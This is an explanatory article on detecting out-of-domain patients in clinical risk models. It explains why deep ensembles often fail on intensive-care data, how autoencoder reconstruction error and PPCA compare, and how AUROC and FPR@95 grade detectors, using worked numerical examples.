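# Why ensembles can fail to flag out-of-domain patients in medical prediction, and how autoencoder-based novelty detection compares

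## What is an out-of-domain patient, and how is a detector scored?

A clinical risk model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate the probability of an event, such as death in hospital or readmission after discharge. It learns from past patients but will return a number for anyone whose data fit its input format, including people quite unlike those patients. Out-of-domain detection identifies such people as they arrive, so that a clinician knows to treat the model's prediction with suspicion. Most papers call this "out-of-distribution" (OOD) detection.

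One way to detect unfamiliar patients is a deep ensemble, in which several neural networks learn the same prediction from different random starts, and their disagreement about a patient serves as the warning. Another is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's record and then rebuilds it, where a badly rebuilt record suggests an unfamiliar patient. *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti, 2020) and *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) found that ensembles mostly did not do well on intensive-care records, though many researchers had expected them to. The strength of that finding depends on which patients the two studies counted as unfamiliar and how they scored a detector.

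### What a risk of 3% leaves out

In both studies, a model uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to estimate whether the patient will die in hospital. Meijerink and colleagues had 21,139 intensive-care stays from one Boston hospital, and 13.23% of them ended in death. For each stay, they computed six statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements) for each of 17 clinical variables over seven stretches of the 48 hours, which gives 714 numbers.

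Of those stays, 18,299 were emergency or urgent admissions, with a death rate of 14.8%. The other 2,840 were elective (planned) admissions, with a death rate of 3.4%. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model only on elective admissions and then applied it to emergency patients. A similar shift could occur if a hospital changed which patients it sends to the unit.

Suppose this model gives an emergency patient a 3% risk of death. For a planned admission, that figure can be based on many similar past patients, of whom about three in a hundred died. For the emergency patient, it is extrapolated from a pattern the model found in other people. The output is 3% in both cases because the network passes the 714 numbers through a fixed formula, and an ordinary formula of this kind has no step that counts how many training patients had similar numbers. Meijerink and colleagues point out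 that a risk score already reflects uncertainty about the outcome but does not necessarily capture the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

These are two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome or from information missing from the record. Two patients can have the same readings for 48 hours, yet on the fifth day one dies of a clot and the other goes home. Data on ten thousand more such patients would make the risk estimate more precise, but only better or additional measurements could distinguish the two. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is right. The emergency patient above is an example, and adding a few thousand emergency admissions to the training set would reduce this uncertainty.

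Aleatoric uncertainty can be high when epistemic uncertainty is low, and vice versa. A predicted risk of 50% in a group that the hospital has treated for decades has high aleatoric uncertainty but very little epistemic uncertainty. The reverse seems true of a 3% risk predicted for a patient with an unknown disease. A useful out-of-domain detector has to respond to epistemic uncertainty, which is difficult because the predicted probability mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

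### Who counts as out-of-domain

A patient is out-of-domain if they come from a different population than the training data, and in-domain otherwise. Ulmer and colleagues express this with two probability distributions, *p*(*x*) for patients' features in the training data and *q*(*x*) for the features of the population a new patient comes from. If the two differ, there has been a covariate shift ("covariates" are input features), and the new patient is out-of-domain.

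Some statisticians define "covariate shift" more strictly. They also require the link between features and outcome, *p*(*y*|*x*), to stay the same, so that a given set of readings carries the same risk as before. Ulmer and colleagues drop that condition, which seems right for a hospital. Their example is COVID-19, where the training data of a model built before the outbreak may not include that combination of symptoms. In early 2020, nobody could be sure that familiar readings still carried the same risk. Routine causes of shift are more common. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) lists changes in the population a hospital serves, in its treatment protocols and in the way it collects data.

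Whether a patient is out-of-domain depends on the population they come from, but a detector uses only the patient's record. If the training data contain no women, every woman is out-of-domain, yet a detector that uses only heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar cannot identify a woman whose readings are typical of the men in the data. Conversely, a detector may flag an extremely sick patient from the usual population because their record is unlike almost any other, even though the patient is in-domain by definition. Every test below includes some errors of these two kinds, which better engineering would not remove.

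### Building a test without an obvious stranger

Out-of-domain images are easy to find. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested a classifier of handwritten digits on printed letters, shrunken black-and-white photographs and random noise. Anyone can see that none of these is a handwritten digit. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark for images, uses the rule that out-of-domain images should share no labels with the training set.

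Out-of-domain examples are harder to find for patient tables. The outcome here is death or survival, and as Ulmer and colleagues point out, a new patient is very unlikely to have a third outcome. Any record the model can read must also have the same columns as the training records, filled with the same kinds of numbers. Researchers therefore have to decide which patients to treat as out-of-domain. According to Meijerink and colleagues, an earlier comparison that favoured ensembles used only one tabular dataset and simulated a shift by randomly flipping categorical entries, which is very different from what happens on a ward. Researchers have since settled on three substitutes for naturally occurring out-of-domain patients.

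The most common test is the withheld-group test. Researchers remove a chosen group of patients from the training data, train the model and the detector on everyone else, and then score both the withheld group and ordinary test patients outside it. A good detector gives the withheld group higher scores. Meijerink and colleagues withheld groups by sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnosis, ranging in size from 319 stays with pancreatic disorders to 18,299 emergency admissions. Ulmer and colleagues added newborns to these groups.

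Zadorozhny and colleagues noticed that many hospitals already have data on out-of-domain patients, because a study's entry criteria exclude some patients. Their model predicted readmission or death after discharge from intensive care, so its training data came from patients' last day in the unit. Data from patients several days short of discharge could then serve as out-of-domain, and should differ more from the training data with each further day before discharge. Using excluded patients also saves work, since one trained detector can score all such groups, whereas withholding groups from the training data requires training a new detector for each.

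Withheld groups have the advantage of resembling the patients hospitals actually see, but results on them are hard to interpret. A low score may mean that the detector is poor or that the group was never very different. To guard against the second possibility, Ulmer and colleagues reported what share of each group's features differed significantly from those of the remaining patients. This check is limited because, with thousands of patients, even a small difference in averages is statistically significant. In one of their datasets, many features of elective admissions differed significantly, yet those patients lay scattered among everyone else in a two-dimensional plot. Withholding a large group also shrinks the training set. Without emergency admissions, at most 2,840 of the 21,139 stays remain.

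The second substitute is another hospital's data, and nearly everyone uses the same two public sources. MIMIC comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which holds 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people. The eICU database covers 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) calls it completely independent of MIMIC, since the Boston hospital is not one of the 208.

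Ulmer and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III and treated eICU patients as out-of-domain, then swapped the two databases. They kept only the clinical variables that both databases record. When plotted together, the two sets of patients hardly overlapped, so a detector should be able to tell them apart. It is less clear what makes them different. The features include how often staff took each measurement, so a detector might separate two hospitals by their charting habits even when their patients are much alike.

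The third substitute, the feature-scaling test, requires no new patients. To imitate a faulty sensor, a software bug or a typing error, researchers pick one feature at random, multiply it by a large factor for every test patient, and compare the altered records with the originals. Meijerink and colleagues used factors of 10 and 1,000 and averaged over 30 features; Ulmer and colleagues used factors of up to 10,000 and 100 features. Unlike in the other two tests, the tester knows exactly what changed and by how much. But this test is the least realistic of the three, because a new kind of patient usually has an unusual combination of ordinary values. A hospital could also catch many of the absurd values this test produces with a simple range check before running the model.

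### Near and far

The labels "near" and "far" refer to how a tester obtained the out-of-domain group. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, the largest benchmark among these studies, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) call a group near if it comes from the same database as the training data and far if it comes from a different one. For example, patients aged 70 or under are a near group for a model trained on older patients from the same database. Scaled features form a separate, synthesized category, which seems to move from near towards far as the scaling factor grows.

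Image researchers distinguish near from far differently. In *OpenOOD*, a near image shows a new kind of object in a familiar style, and a far image also differs in style. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, 2026) describes the current version of that benchmark as sorting images by similarity to the training data. For patients, the label records the source of the data rather than a measured distance. Near groups usually overlap heavily with the training data, but the newborns are one exception. They count as near because they come from MIMIC, like the adults, yet they had the largest share of differing features of any group that Ulmer and colleagues tried.

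Zadorozhny and colleagues focus on near groups because these are harder to detect and more likely to turn up in a hospital. They also concede that nobody can test a detector against every possible input. A good result is therefore evidence only that the detector works on the tested groups and others like them, and a hospital has to judge whether its own unfamiliar patients will be similar.

### Grading the scores

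Every detector discussed here gives each patient a novelty score, which is meant to be higher for out-of-domain patients. A hospital picks a threshold and flags every patient who scores at or above it. Researchers usually compare detectors without choosing a threshold, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of out-of-domain patients flagged against the share of in-domain patients flagged, for every possible threshold.

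Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the AUROC as the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Here the positives are out-of-domain patients. Suppose four in-domain patients have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two out-of-domain patients have scores of 2.5 and 5. There are eight ways to pair an out-of-domain patient with an in-domain one. The patient at 5 scores higher than all four in-domain patients, and the patient at 2.5 scores higher than only those at 1 and 2. The out-of-domain patient therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75.

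A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, and 0.5 to 0.6 is a failure. The same papers also use AUROC to grade the risk model, where it is the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. A model can do well at predicting risk and badly at detecting out-of-domain patients, so it matters which task a given AUROC refers to.

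An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than random guessing because unfamiliar patients tend to get lower novelty scores than familiar ones. A doctor who relied on these scores would trust the model most on the patients least like those it was trained on. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, one detector used a standard neural network's confidence in its own prediction, with low confidence counting as novelty. When the network was trained on MIMIC-IV and the unfamiliar patients came from eICU, the AUROC was 0.134. This means that in about 87% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar patient, the unfamiliar patient got the lower novelty score.

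Reversing such a detector's scores helps only if one already knows what kind of out-of-domain patient to expect. Reversal would give 0.866 in this case, but on patients from other care units of the same Boston hospital, it would lower the same detector's result from 0.66 to 0.34.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital has to use one. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection, measures performance at a single strict setting. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) defines it as the share of in-domain examples a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of out-of-domain examples. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. The small example above has two out-of-domain patients, so catching at least 95% of them means catching both. The threshold must drop to 2.5 to do this, which also flags the in-domain patients at 3 and 4, so FPR@95 is 50%.

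FPR@95 has a second meaning. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats in-domain examples as the positives. It sets the threshold so that 95% of in-domain examples pass, and reports the share of out-of-domain examples that also pass. On the six patients above, both versions happen to give 50%. If the out-of-domain patient at 2.5 were at 0.5 instead, the first version would rise to 100%, while the second would stay at 50%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report FPR@95 without stating which group is positive, so their figures can be used to rank detectors but not to predict how many false alarms a ward would get.

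Even so, FPR@95 can show errors that AUROC hides. When their autoencoder was trained on eICU and the out-of-domain patients came from MIMIC-IV, it had an AUROC of 0.965, excellent on the rough scale, but an FPR@95 of 17.5%. Whichever definition of FPR@95 applies, about one in six patients from one of the two groups was misclassified. Neither measure accounts for how rare out-of-domain patients are, which largely determines the number of false alarms in practice.

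## How does an ensemble turn disagreement into an uncertainty score?

A deep ensemble gives each patient several risk estimates, which researchers combine into a novelty score. Some formulas for this score measure how much the estimates differ, while others use only their average, so the same patient can look very unfamiliar under one formula and ordinary under another.

### Training the members

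Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell set out the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes. The recipe trains five networks this way by default. Each network, or member, trains independently on the whole training set, with its own random starting weights and its own shuffled order of the data. For a new patient, each member predicts a risk, and the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average.

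Meijerink and colleagues built their mortality ensemble this way, with five members that each had two hidden layers of 100 units. Each member received the same 714 numbers for a patient and returned its own estimate of the patient's risk of death.

Different starting weights lead to different networks because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights affect which of them training reaches. Many older ensembles relied instead on bootstrapping, which trains each member on *N* random draws from the *N* training patients, putting each patient back after the draw. The chance that a given patient is drawn at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, or about 63% when *N* is large, so each member misses more than a third of the patients. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrapping made their ensembles worse.

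### Other ways to get several predictions

Bootstrapping still makes sense for logistic regression, because only one setting of the weights fits best, so every random start would lead to the same model. Meijerink and colleagues trained five logistic regressions on bootstrap samples as a simple counterpart to their deep ensemble. Ulmer and colleagues bootstrapped neural networks and tested three other variants of the deep ensemble.

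MC dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to prevent overfitting, and normally all units are on when the network makes predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving dropout on during prediction, running the same input through the network many times and averaging the results. Meijerink and colleagues used 100 runs per patient.

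*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduced Bayes-by-Backprop, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. This typically doubles the number of learned parameters, but it lets one sample any number of complete networks from the distributions.

An anchored ensemble is a deep ensemble with an added penalty on the distance between each member's weights and a random set of "anchor" weights drawn for that member. Ordinary regularisation penalises distance from zero, which pulls all members towards the same solution. The starting weights can also serve as the anchor, but Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), who used this method in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, got better results when they drew the two separately.

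### From several risks to one number

These methods all produce a list of risks for each patient, so the same formulas apply to every method. Here, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the risks from the *k* members, and *m* is their average.

The maximum class probability is the ensemble's predicted probability for the more likely outcome, which is the larger of *m* and 1 − *m*. A high value means high confidence, so the novelty score is 1 minus this probability.

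Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

*H*(*m*) = −*m* ln *m* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *m*)

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. It is highest, at ln 2 (about 0.693), when the average risk is 0.5, and falls to zero as the risk approaches 0 or 1. Both Ulmer and colleagues and *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) print the right formula but describe this relationship backwards in words. Meijerink and colleagues, who used entropy as their ensemble's novelty score, describe it correctly.

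When there are only two outcomes, maximum class probability and predictive entropy both depend only on how far *m* is from 0.5, so they rank patients identically and have the same AUROC. Both give the same score when five members all predict 0.5 as when five members' predictions differ widely but average 0.5.

The standard deviation across members does measure disagreement:

*σ* = √[ ((*p*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*p*ₖ − *m*)²) / *k* ]

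Ulmer and colleagues' printed formula omits the squares and the square root, presumably by mistake, so it would always give zero because the positive and negative differences from the average cancel out.

Mutual information takes the predictive entropy and subtracts the average entropy of the individual members:

*I* = *H*(*m*) − [*H*(*p*₁) + … + *H*(*p*ₖ)] / *k*

The subtracted part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the uncertainty that remains even if one trusts a single member completely. The remainder estimates epistemic uncertainty. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, explain it as the information one would gain about the right weights by learning the outcome for this input. If all members give the same risk, learning the outcome gives no reason to prefer one over another, so the gain is zero. They also show that the variance,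 the square of the standard deviation, is the leading term in a series expansion of mutual information, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

### Three patients

Suppose an ensemble of five members scores three patients.

| Patient | Members' risks | Average risk | 1 − maximum probability | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
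| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

Patient A could be a familiar case whose outcome is equally likely to go either way. Predictive entropy is at its maximum, so a hospital that used it as a novelty score would flag this patient even if the training data contained thousands of similar patients. Mutual information is zero because every ensemble member predicts the same probability.

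For patient B, each member at 0.05 or 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.199, and the one at 0.5 has 0.693. Their average is 0.297. The entropy of the mean prediction is also 0.693, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0.297, or about 0.40. An ensemble is supposed to flag patients like this, and both kinds of score do.

Patient C has low values on all four scores. A hospital could flag C by predictive entropy only if it set the threshold so low that it also flagged everyone with an average risk between 2.2% and 97.8%. Mutual information has the same problem, since an unremarkable patient whose five estimates are 10%, 11%, 13%, 15% and 16% has a mutual information of 0.002, which is higher than C's. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an average risk near 0% or 100% guarantees low mutual information too.

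The formulas use only the five risks. Patient C's record might contain a combination of readings that no training patient had, or a blood pressure in the wrong units. If all five members still return a risk near 98%, no practical threshold on any of these scores will flag the patient. An ensemble can therefore detect an unfamiliar patient only if its members disagree or at least make less confident predictions.

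### Why researchers expected disagreement

Training corrects a network's errors only on the training patients. Members that have learned the task therefore give roughly the same, correct risk for patients similar to many in the training data. They may disagree about patients unlike any in that data, because nothing in training pushes them towards the same answer. Pearce and colleagues describe this as the simple intuition behind ensembles, and Meijerink and colleagues compare the members to experts whose opinions differ about unusual cases.

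Pearce and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could produce such differences. Many networks contain hidden units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, and some of these units may stay at zero for every training patient. The weight connecting such a unit to the output then has no effect on how well the network fits the data, so without regularisation it keeps its random starting value. An unusual patient may switch the unit on, and each member then adds a different random amount to its prediction. Ordinary regularisation shrinks these weights towards zero in every member, which removes much of the difference. Anchoring preserves it by moving each member's weights to that member's own anchor.

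Averaging the predictions of several networks should correct the overconfidence of a single network. Gal and Ghahramani describe a network that continues a trend far beyond its training data and gives one class a probability of 1. If several plausible networks continue the trend in different directions, their average prediction is closer to 0.5 and predictive entropy rises.

Ensemble members are expected to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in the method makes them do so. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement is calculated without explicitly comparing new inputs with the training inputs. Researchers therefore have to test whether the members disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and with common types of network, all the members can extrapolate to the same confident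 answer.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that these scores express uncertainty about the label, not about whether the input is out-of-domain. It argues that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as in-domain data accumulate, while out-of-domain inputs remain just as possible as before. The idle weights may partly answer this argument, since more patients of the usual kind would not necessarily determine their values. The point about labels is harder to answer because, as patient C illustrates, the ensemble may show no uncertainty about the outcome of a patient unlike any in its training data.

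### The early evidence: images and ad clicks

The experiments that made deep ensembles popular used images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on one kind of image and tested them on another: handwritten digits then letters, house numbers then photographs of objects, and dogs then other things. In the first two experiments, they also tested MC dropout. It was confident about some of the foreign images, whereas the ensemble's predictive entropy on foreign images rose much faster as they added members. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. This fits the theory, but it also shows that agreement depends on resemblance to a known class, and a foreign input may resemble one by accident.

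These conditions were favourable because the foreign images belonged to classes the network had never learned. In Pearce and colleagues' experiments, the benefit appeared smaller for inputs closer to the training data. They trained five-member ensembles on pictures of clothing and counted how often the averaged prediction gave one class a probability of at least 90%. On random noise, an ordinary regularised ensemble did so 14% of the time and an anchored one 0.6%. On the foreign category closest to the training data, the figures were 43% and 45%, so anchoring did not help.

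*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) ran a much larger comparison, in which ensembles of ten networks performed best on most measures. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. But in the tests on handwritten digits, most of the methods were highly confident about images of an entirely different kind.

The only tabular dataset that Ovadia and colleagues used came from online advertising, and Meijerink and colleagues later criticised it as too narrow. It held 37 million records with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, and the task was to predict whether someone would click on an ad. To imitate a shift, Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced categorical values with new ones and raised the probability of replacement in steps. At most levels of shift, ensembles had the best AUROC and the best Brier score, which is the average squared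 gap between predicted probability and outcome. MC dropout had a better Brier score than ensembles once the probability of replacement passed 60%.

This result provides little evidence about detecting unfamiliar patients, because both measures assess how well the model predicted clicks on the altered records, not whether its uncertainty could be used to distinguish those records from unaltered ones.

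More recent work still supports ensembles for images. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) calls them the de facto gold standard for this kind of estimate, and in *probly* (2026) a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting foreign images. Results for tabular data are less consistent. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared deep ensembles with MC dropout and with BatchEnsemble, which needs less compute because its members share most of their weights. On shifted data, a different method had the highest epistemic uncertainty for each of the three datasets.

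Researchers also don't agree on which score to use. Schweighofer and colleagues tested scores on 16 pairs of familiar and foreign image datasets. A measure of disagreement did best on only one pair, while predictive entropy was among the best overall. Disagreement worked better when they moderately corrupted familiar images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty clearly beat total uncertainty on every dataset for ensembles of neural networks, but not always for ensembles of decision trees. These findings may differ because, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns, such rankings partly reflect the kind of shift in the test.

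*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a five-member ensemble on MIMIC-III, with adult intensive-care patients as in-domain and newborns as out-of-domain. Maximum class probability had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.752 for mutual information and 0.750 for variance. The two disagreement scores therefore detected newborns somewhat better, but the figures come from a single trained ensemble, and a gap of 0.05 could be partly luck. Even the higher AUROCs were only fair on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, even though newborns are an unusually distinct group.

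## How does an autoencoder recognise an unfamiliar patient, and what can it miss?

Unlike an ensemble, whose novelty scores depend only on its members' risk estimates, an autoencoder estimates no risk and scores the patient's record itself.

### Compressing and rebuilding a record

An autoencoder is two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a patient's features into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder rebuilds a full set of features from it. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. Ulmer and colleagues used a code of 15 numbers for 588 features per patient. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to minimise the average difference between the original and rebuilt records of the training patients.

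The autoencoder can compress 588 features into 15 numbers because the features overlap heavily. The features summarise only 14 clinical variables, and many of the periods they cover are nested. For example, the first tenth of the 48 hours lies inside the first quarter, which lies inside the first half. A patient with a high average heart rate in one period usually has a high average in the others. The code can therefore store a few general levels and trends, and the decoder fills in the rest using relationships found among the training patients. If those relationships don't hold for a new patient, the decoder fills in the wrong values.

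The reconstruction error, which serves as the novelty score, adds up the mistakes. For a patient with *D* features *x*₁ to *x*_D, which the decoder returns as *x̂*₁ to *x̂*_D, it is

*E* = (*x*₁ − *x̂*₁)² + … + (*x*_D − *x̂*_D)²

Some researchers divide this sum by *D*, which doesn't change how patients rank.

Neither training nor scoring uses the outcome, so a hospital can run the same detector beside any risk model and replace the model without retraining the detector. But the detector has no information about which features matter for survival. An odd value in a feature that the risk model ignores raises the novelty score as much as one in a feature that decides the prediction. And if a new treatment halved the death rate among patients whose readings looked the same as before, the risk model's old predictions for them would be wrong, but their reconstruction errors would not change.

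### What the variational version adds

Meijerink and colleagues used a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each patient as a probability distribution instead of a single point. For every number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *s*². The decoder then tries to rebuild the patient from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Yong and Brintrup (2022) explain in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* that the encoder and decoder are ordinary networks with fixed weights, so only the code is random.

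Training a VAE minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty. In the usual version, the penalty for each number in the code is

½ (*μ*² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²)

This term is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and it grows as a patient's code moves away from the centre. It discourages the encoder from giving every patient an isolated, distant code, so neighbouring codes tend to decode to similar records.

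Because of the penalty, a VAE also models how likely each record is. When suitably scaled, the reconstruction error and the penalty together give an upper limit on the record's negative log-likelihood. Squared error can serve as the reconstruction error here because it corresponds to assuming normally distributed errors with fixed variance, and Yong and Brintrup also use it this way. Meijerink and colleagues, however, used only the reconstruction error as their novelty score, and leaving out the penalty can matter a great deal.

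### Two blood pressures

Suppose the record has only two features, systolic pressure and mean arterial pressure, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. In the training data, the two rise and fall together. An autoencoder with a code of one number can therefore reconstruct them well by storing the average of the two standardised values and returning it for both features. This moves each patient to the nearest point on the line where the two values are equal.

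The autoencoder reconstructs a patient at (0.5, 0.3) as (0.4, 0.4). Each feature is off by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It reconstructs a patient at (2, −2) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 4 + 4 = 8.

Suppose systolic pressure averages 120 mmHg with a standard deviation of 20, and mean arterial pressure averages 80 mmHg with a standard deviation of 12. The second patient then has a systolic pressure of 160 and a mean arterial pressure of 56. Either value alone would be unremarkable in intensive care. But mean arterial pressure is roughly the diastolic pressure plus a third of the difference between systolic and diastolic, which would put this patient's diastolic pressure at 4 mmHg, so one of the two readings is almost certainly wrong. The autoencoder flags this record, which separate checks on each value would miss.

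A patient at (10, 10) has a systolic pressure of 320 and a mean pressure of 200. The average of 10 and 10 is 10, so the autoencoder reconstructs the patient as (10, 10) and the error is exactly 0. It therefore scores this record as more familiar than the ordinary patient at (0.5, 0.3), although even a simple range check would have caught it.

A more ordinary version of this failure could happen when a model moves to another hospital. Suppose the new hospital records both pressures in kilopascals, and nobody converts them. An average patient's 120 and 80 become 16 and 10.7, which the model standardises to −5.20 and −5.78. These values are absurd, but they lie close to the line, so the squared error is only 0.17. If the hospital had switched units for systolic pressure alone, the patient would be at (−5.20, 0), with an error of 13.5. The feature-scaling test resembles this second mistake because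 it breaks the relationships an autoencoder relies on. A good result on it is therefore little evidence that an autoencoder would detect faults that move several features together.

### A linear relative that scores by likelihood

Ulmer and colleagues also tested probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA). Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the training patients vary most and keeps only a patient's position along those directions. For the two pressures, the main direction is the same line as before. PPCA turns this into a probability model, in which a patient is a random position along the kept directions plus random noise of equal size in every feature. The result is a multivariate normal distribution with the covariance matrix

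*C* = *WW*ᵀ + *σ*²*I*

where the columns of *W* hold the kept directions, *σ*² is the variance of the noise and *I* is the identity matrix. The novelty score is the negative log-probability of the record. Apart from a constant that is the same for everyone, this equals half of

(*x* − *m*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*)

where *m* is the average training record. This expression is a squared distance from the average patient that counts more heavily in directions where patients seldom vary. Ulmer and colleagues kept 15 directions, to match the length of their autoencoder's code.

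Suppose the two pressures have a correlation of 0.9. The variance among patients is then 1.9 along the line and 0.1 across it. PPCA divides the squared distance along the line by 1.9 and the squared distance across it by 0.1, then adds the results.

| Patient | Rebuilt as | Squared reconstruction error | PPCA squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| (2, −2) | (0, 0) | 8 | 80 |
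| (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 0 | 105 |
| Both pressures in kilopascals: (−5.20, −5.78) | (−5.49, −5.49) | 0.17 | 33 |

The patient whose pressures are in kilopascals has an unremarkable reconstruction error. If the pressures follow a normal distribution, about one in five familiar patients has a larger error. PPCA gives the kilopascal patient a distance about ninety times that of the first patient. Like the autoencoder, PPCA responds to the broken correlation at (2, −2), but it also measures how far along the line a patient lies.

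So the blind spot comes more from the score than from the compression. A VAE scored by its full loss should also catch the patient at (10, 10), as long as the encoder places that patient's code far from the centre, where the penalty is large. PPCA can represent only straight-line relationships and a single cloud of patients around one average, whereas an autoencoder with nonlinear layers can represent curved relationships and several distinct groups.

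### Perfect reconstructions far from any patient

The two-pressure example generalises: reconstruction error ignores any displacement that the decoder can reproduce. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for PCA and for autoencoders without nonlinear layers. Write the *d* kept directions as the columns of a matrix *V*, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. A record *x*, measured from the average patient, comes back as *xVV*ᵀ. Now choose any *d* numbers, call the list *c*, and build the record *a* = *cV*ᵀ. Its reconstruction is

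*aVV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ*VV*ᵀ = *cV*ᵀ = *a*

because *V*ᵀ*V* is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large the numbers in *c* are, so there are perfectly rebuilt records at any distance from the training data. With a code of 15 numbers, they fill a flat 15-dimensional space that extends without limit.

Practical autoencoders have nonlinear layers, and no general proof of this kind covers them. But Bouman and Heskes show that the simplest nonlinear case behaves the same way. In their example, all the training data lie on the line where two features are equal. A network with ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and increase linearly above it, can learn to reconstruct that line perfectly, even far beyond the last training point. Their explanation for larger networks is that no further units switch on or off past the edge of the data, so the network acts as a single linear formula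 and the proof roughly applies. The encoder and decoder may not match perfectly in that region, in which case the error eventually increases.

In tests on small artificial tables with two features and 100 points per group, an autoencoder with ReLU units was trained on one cloud of points. It reconstructed a region well outside the cloud almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the cloud itself. Training on two separate clouds produced another such region in the empty space between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for extreme inputs, mostly removed the first problem, but a form of the second remained. Deep networks with sigmoid units are also harder to train.

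In their experiment on real data, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They then picked codes, decoded them into artificial images and fed those images back in. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0 and 1, rebuilt a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real training images.

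These results show that the holes exist, but they give much less evidence of how often a real patient would fall into one, because the researchers searched for failures among images that the decoder itself had produced, which are the most likely to come back unchanged. Whether a hole appeared depended on the random start and the choice of digits, and some holes vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. This instability is a problem because a hospital with data only on familiar patients cannot tell whether its own autoencoder has such a hole. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for badly missed inputs before relying on a detector. They could search a grid because their code had only two numbers, and for longer codes they suggest an optimiser that looks for distant records with low error.

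An autoencoder can miss an unfamiliar patient because training lowers its error on familiar examples but, according to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), does not constrain the error anywhere else. Ideally, the error would rise as records become rarer in the training data. The normalized autoencoder is meant to enforce this by making the network learn the distribution of the data.

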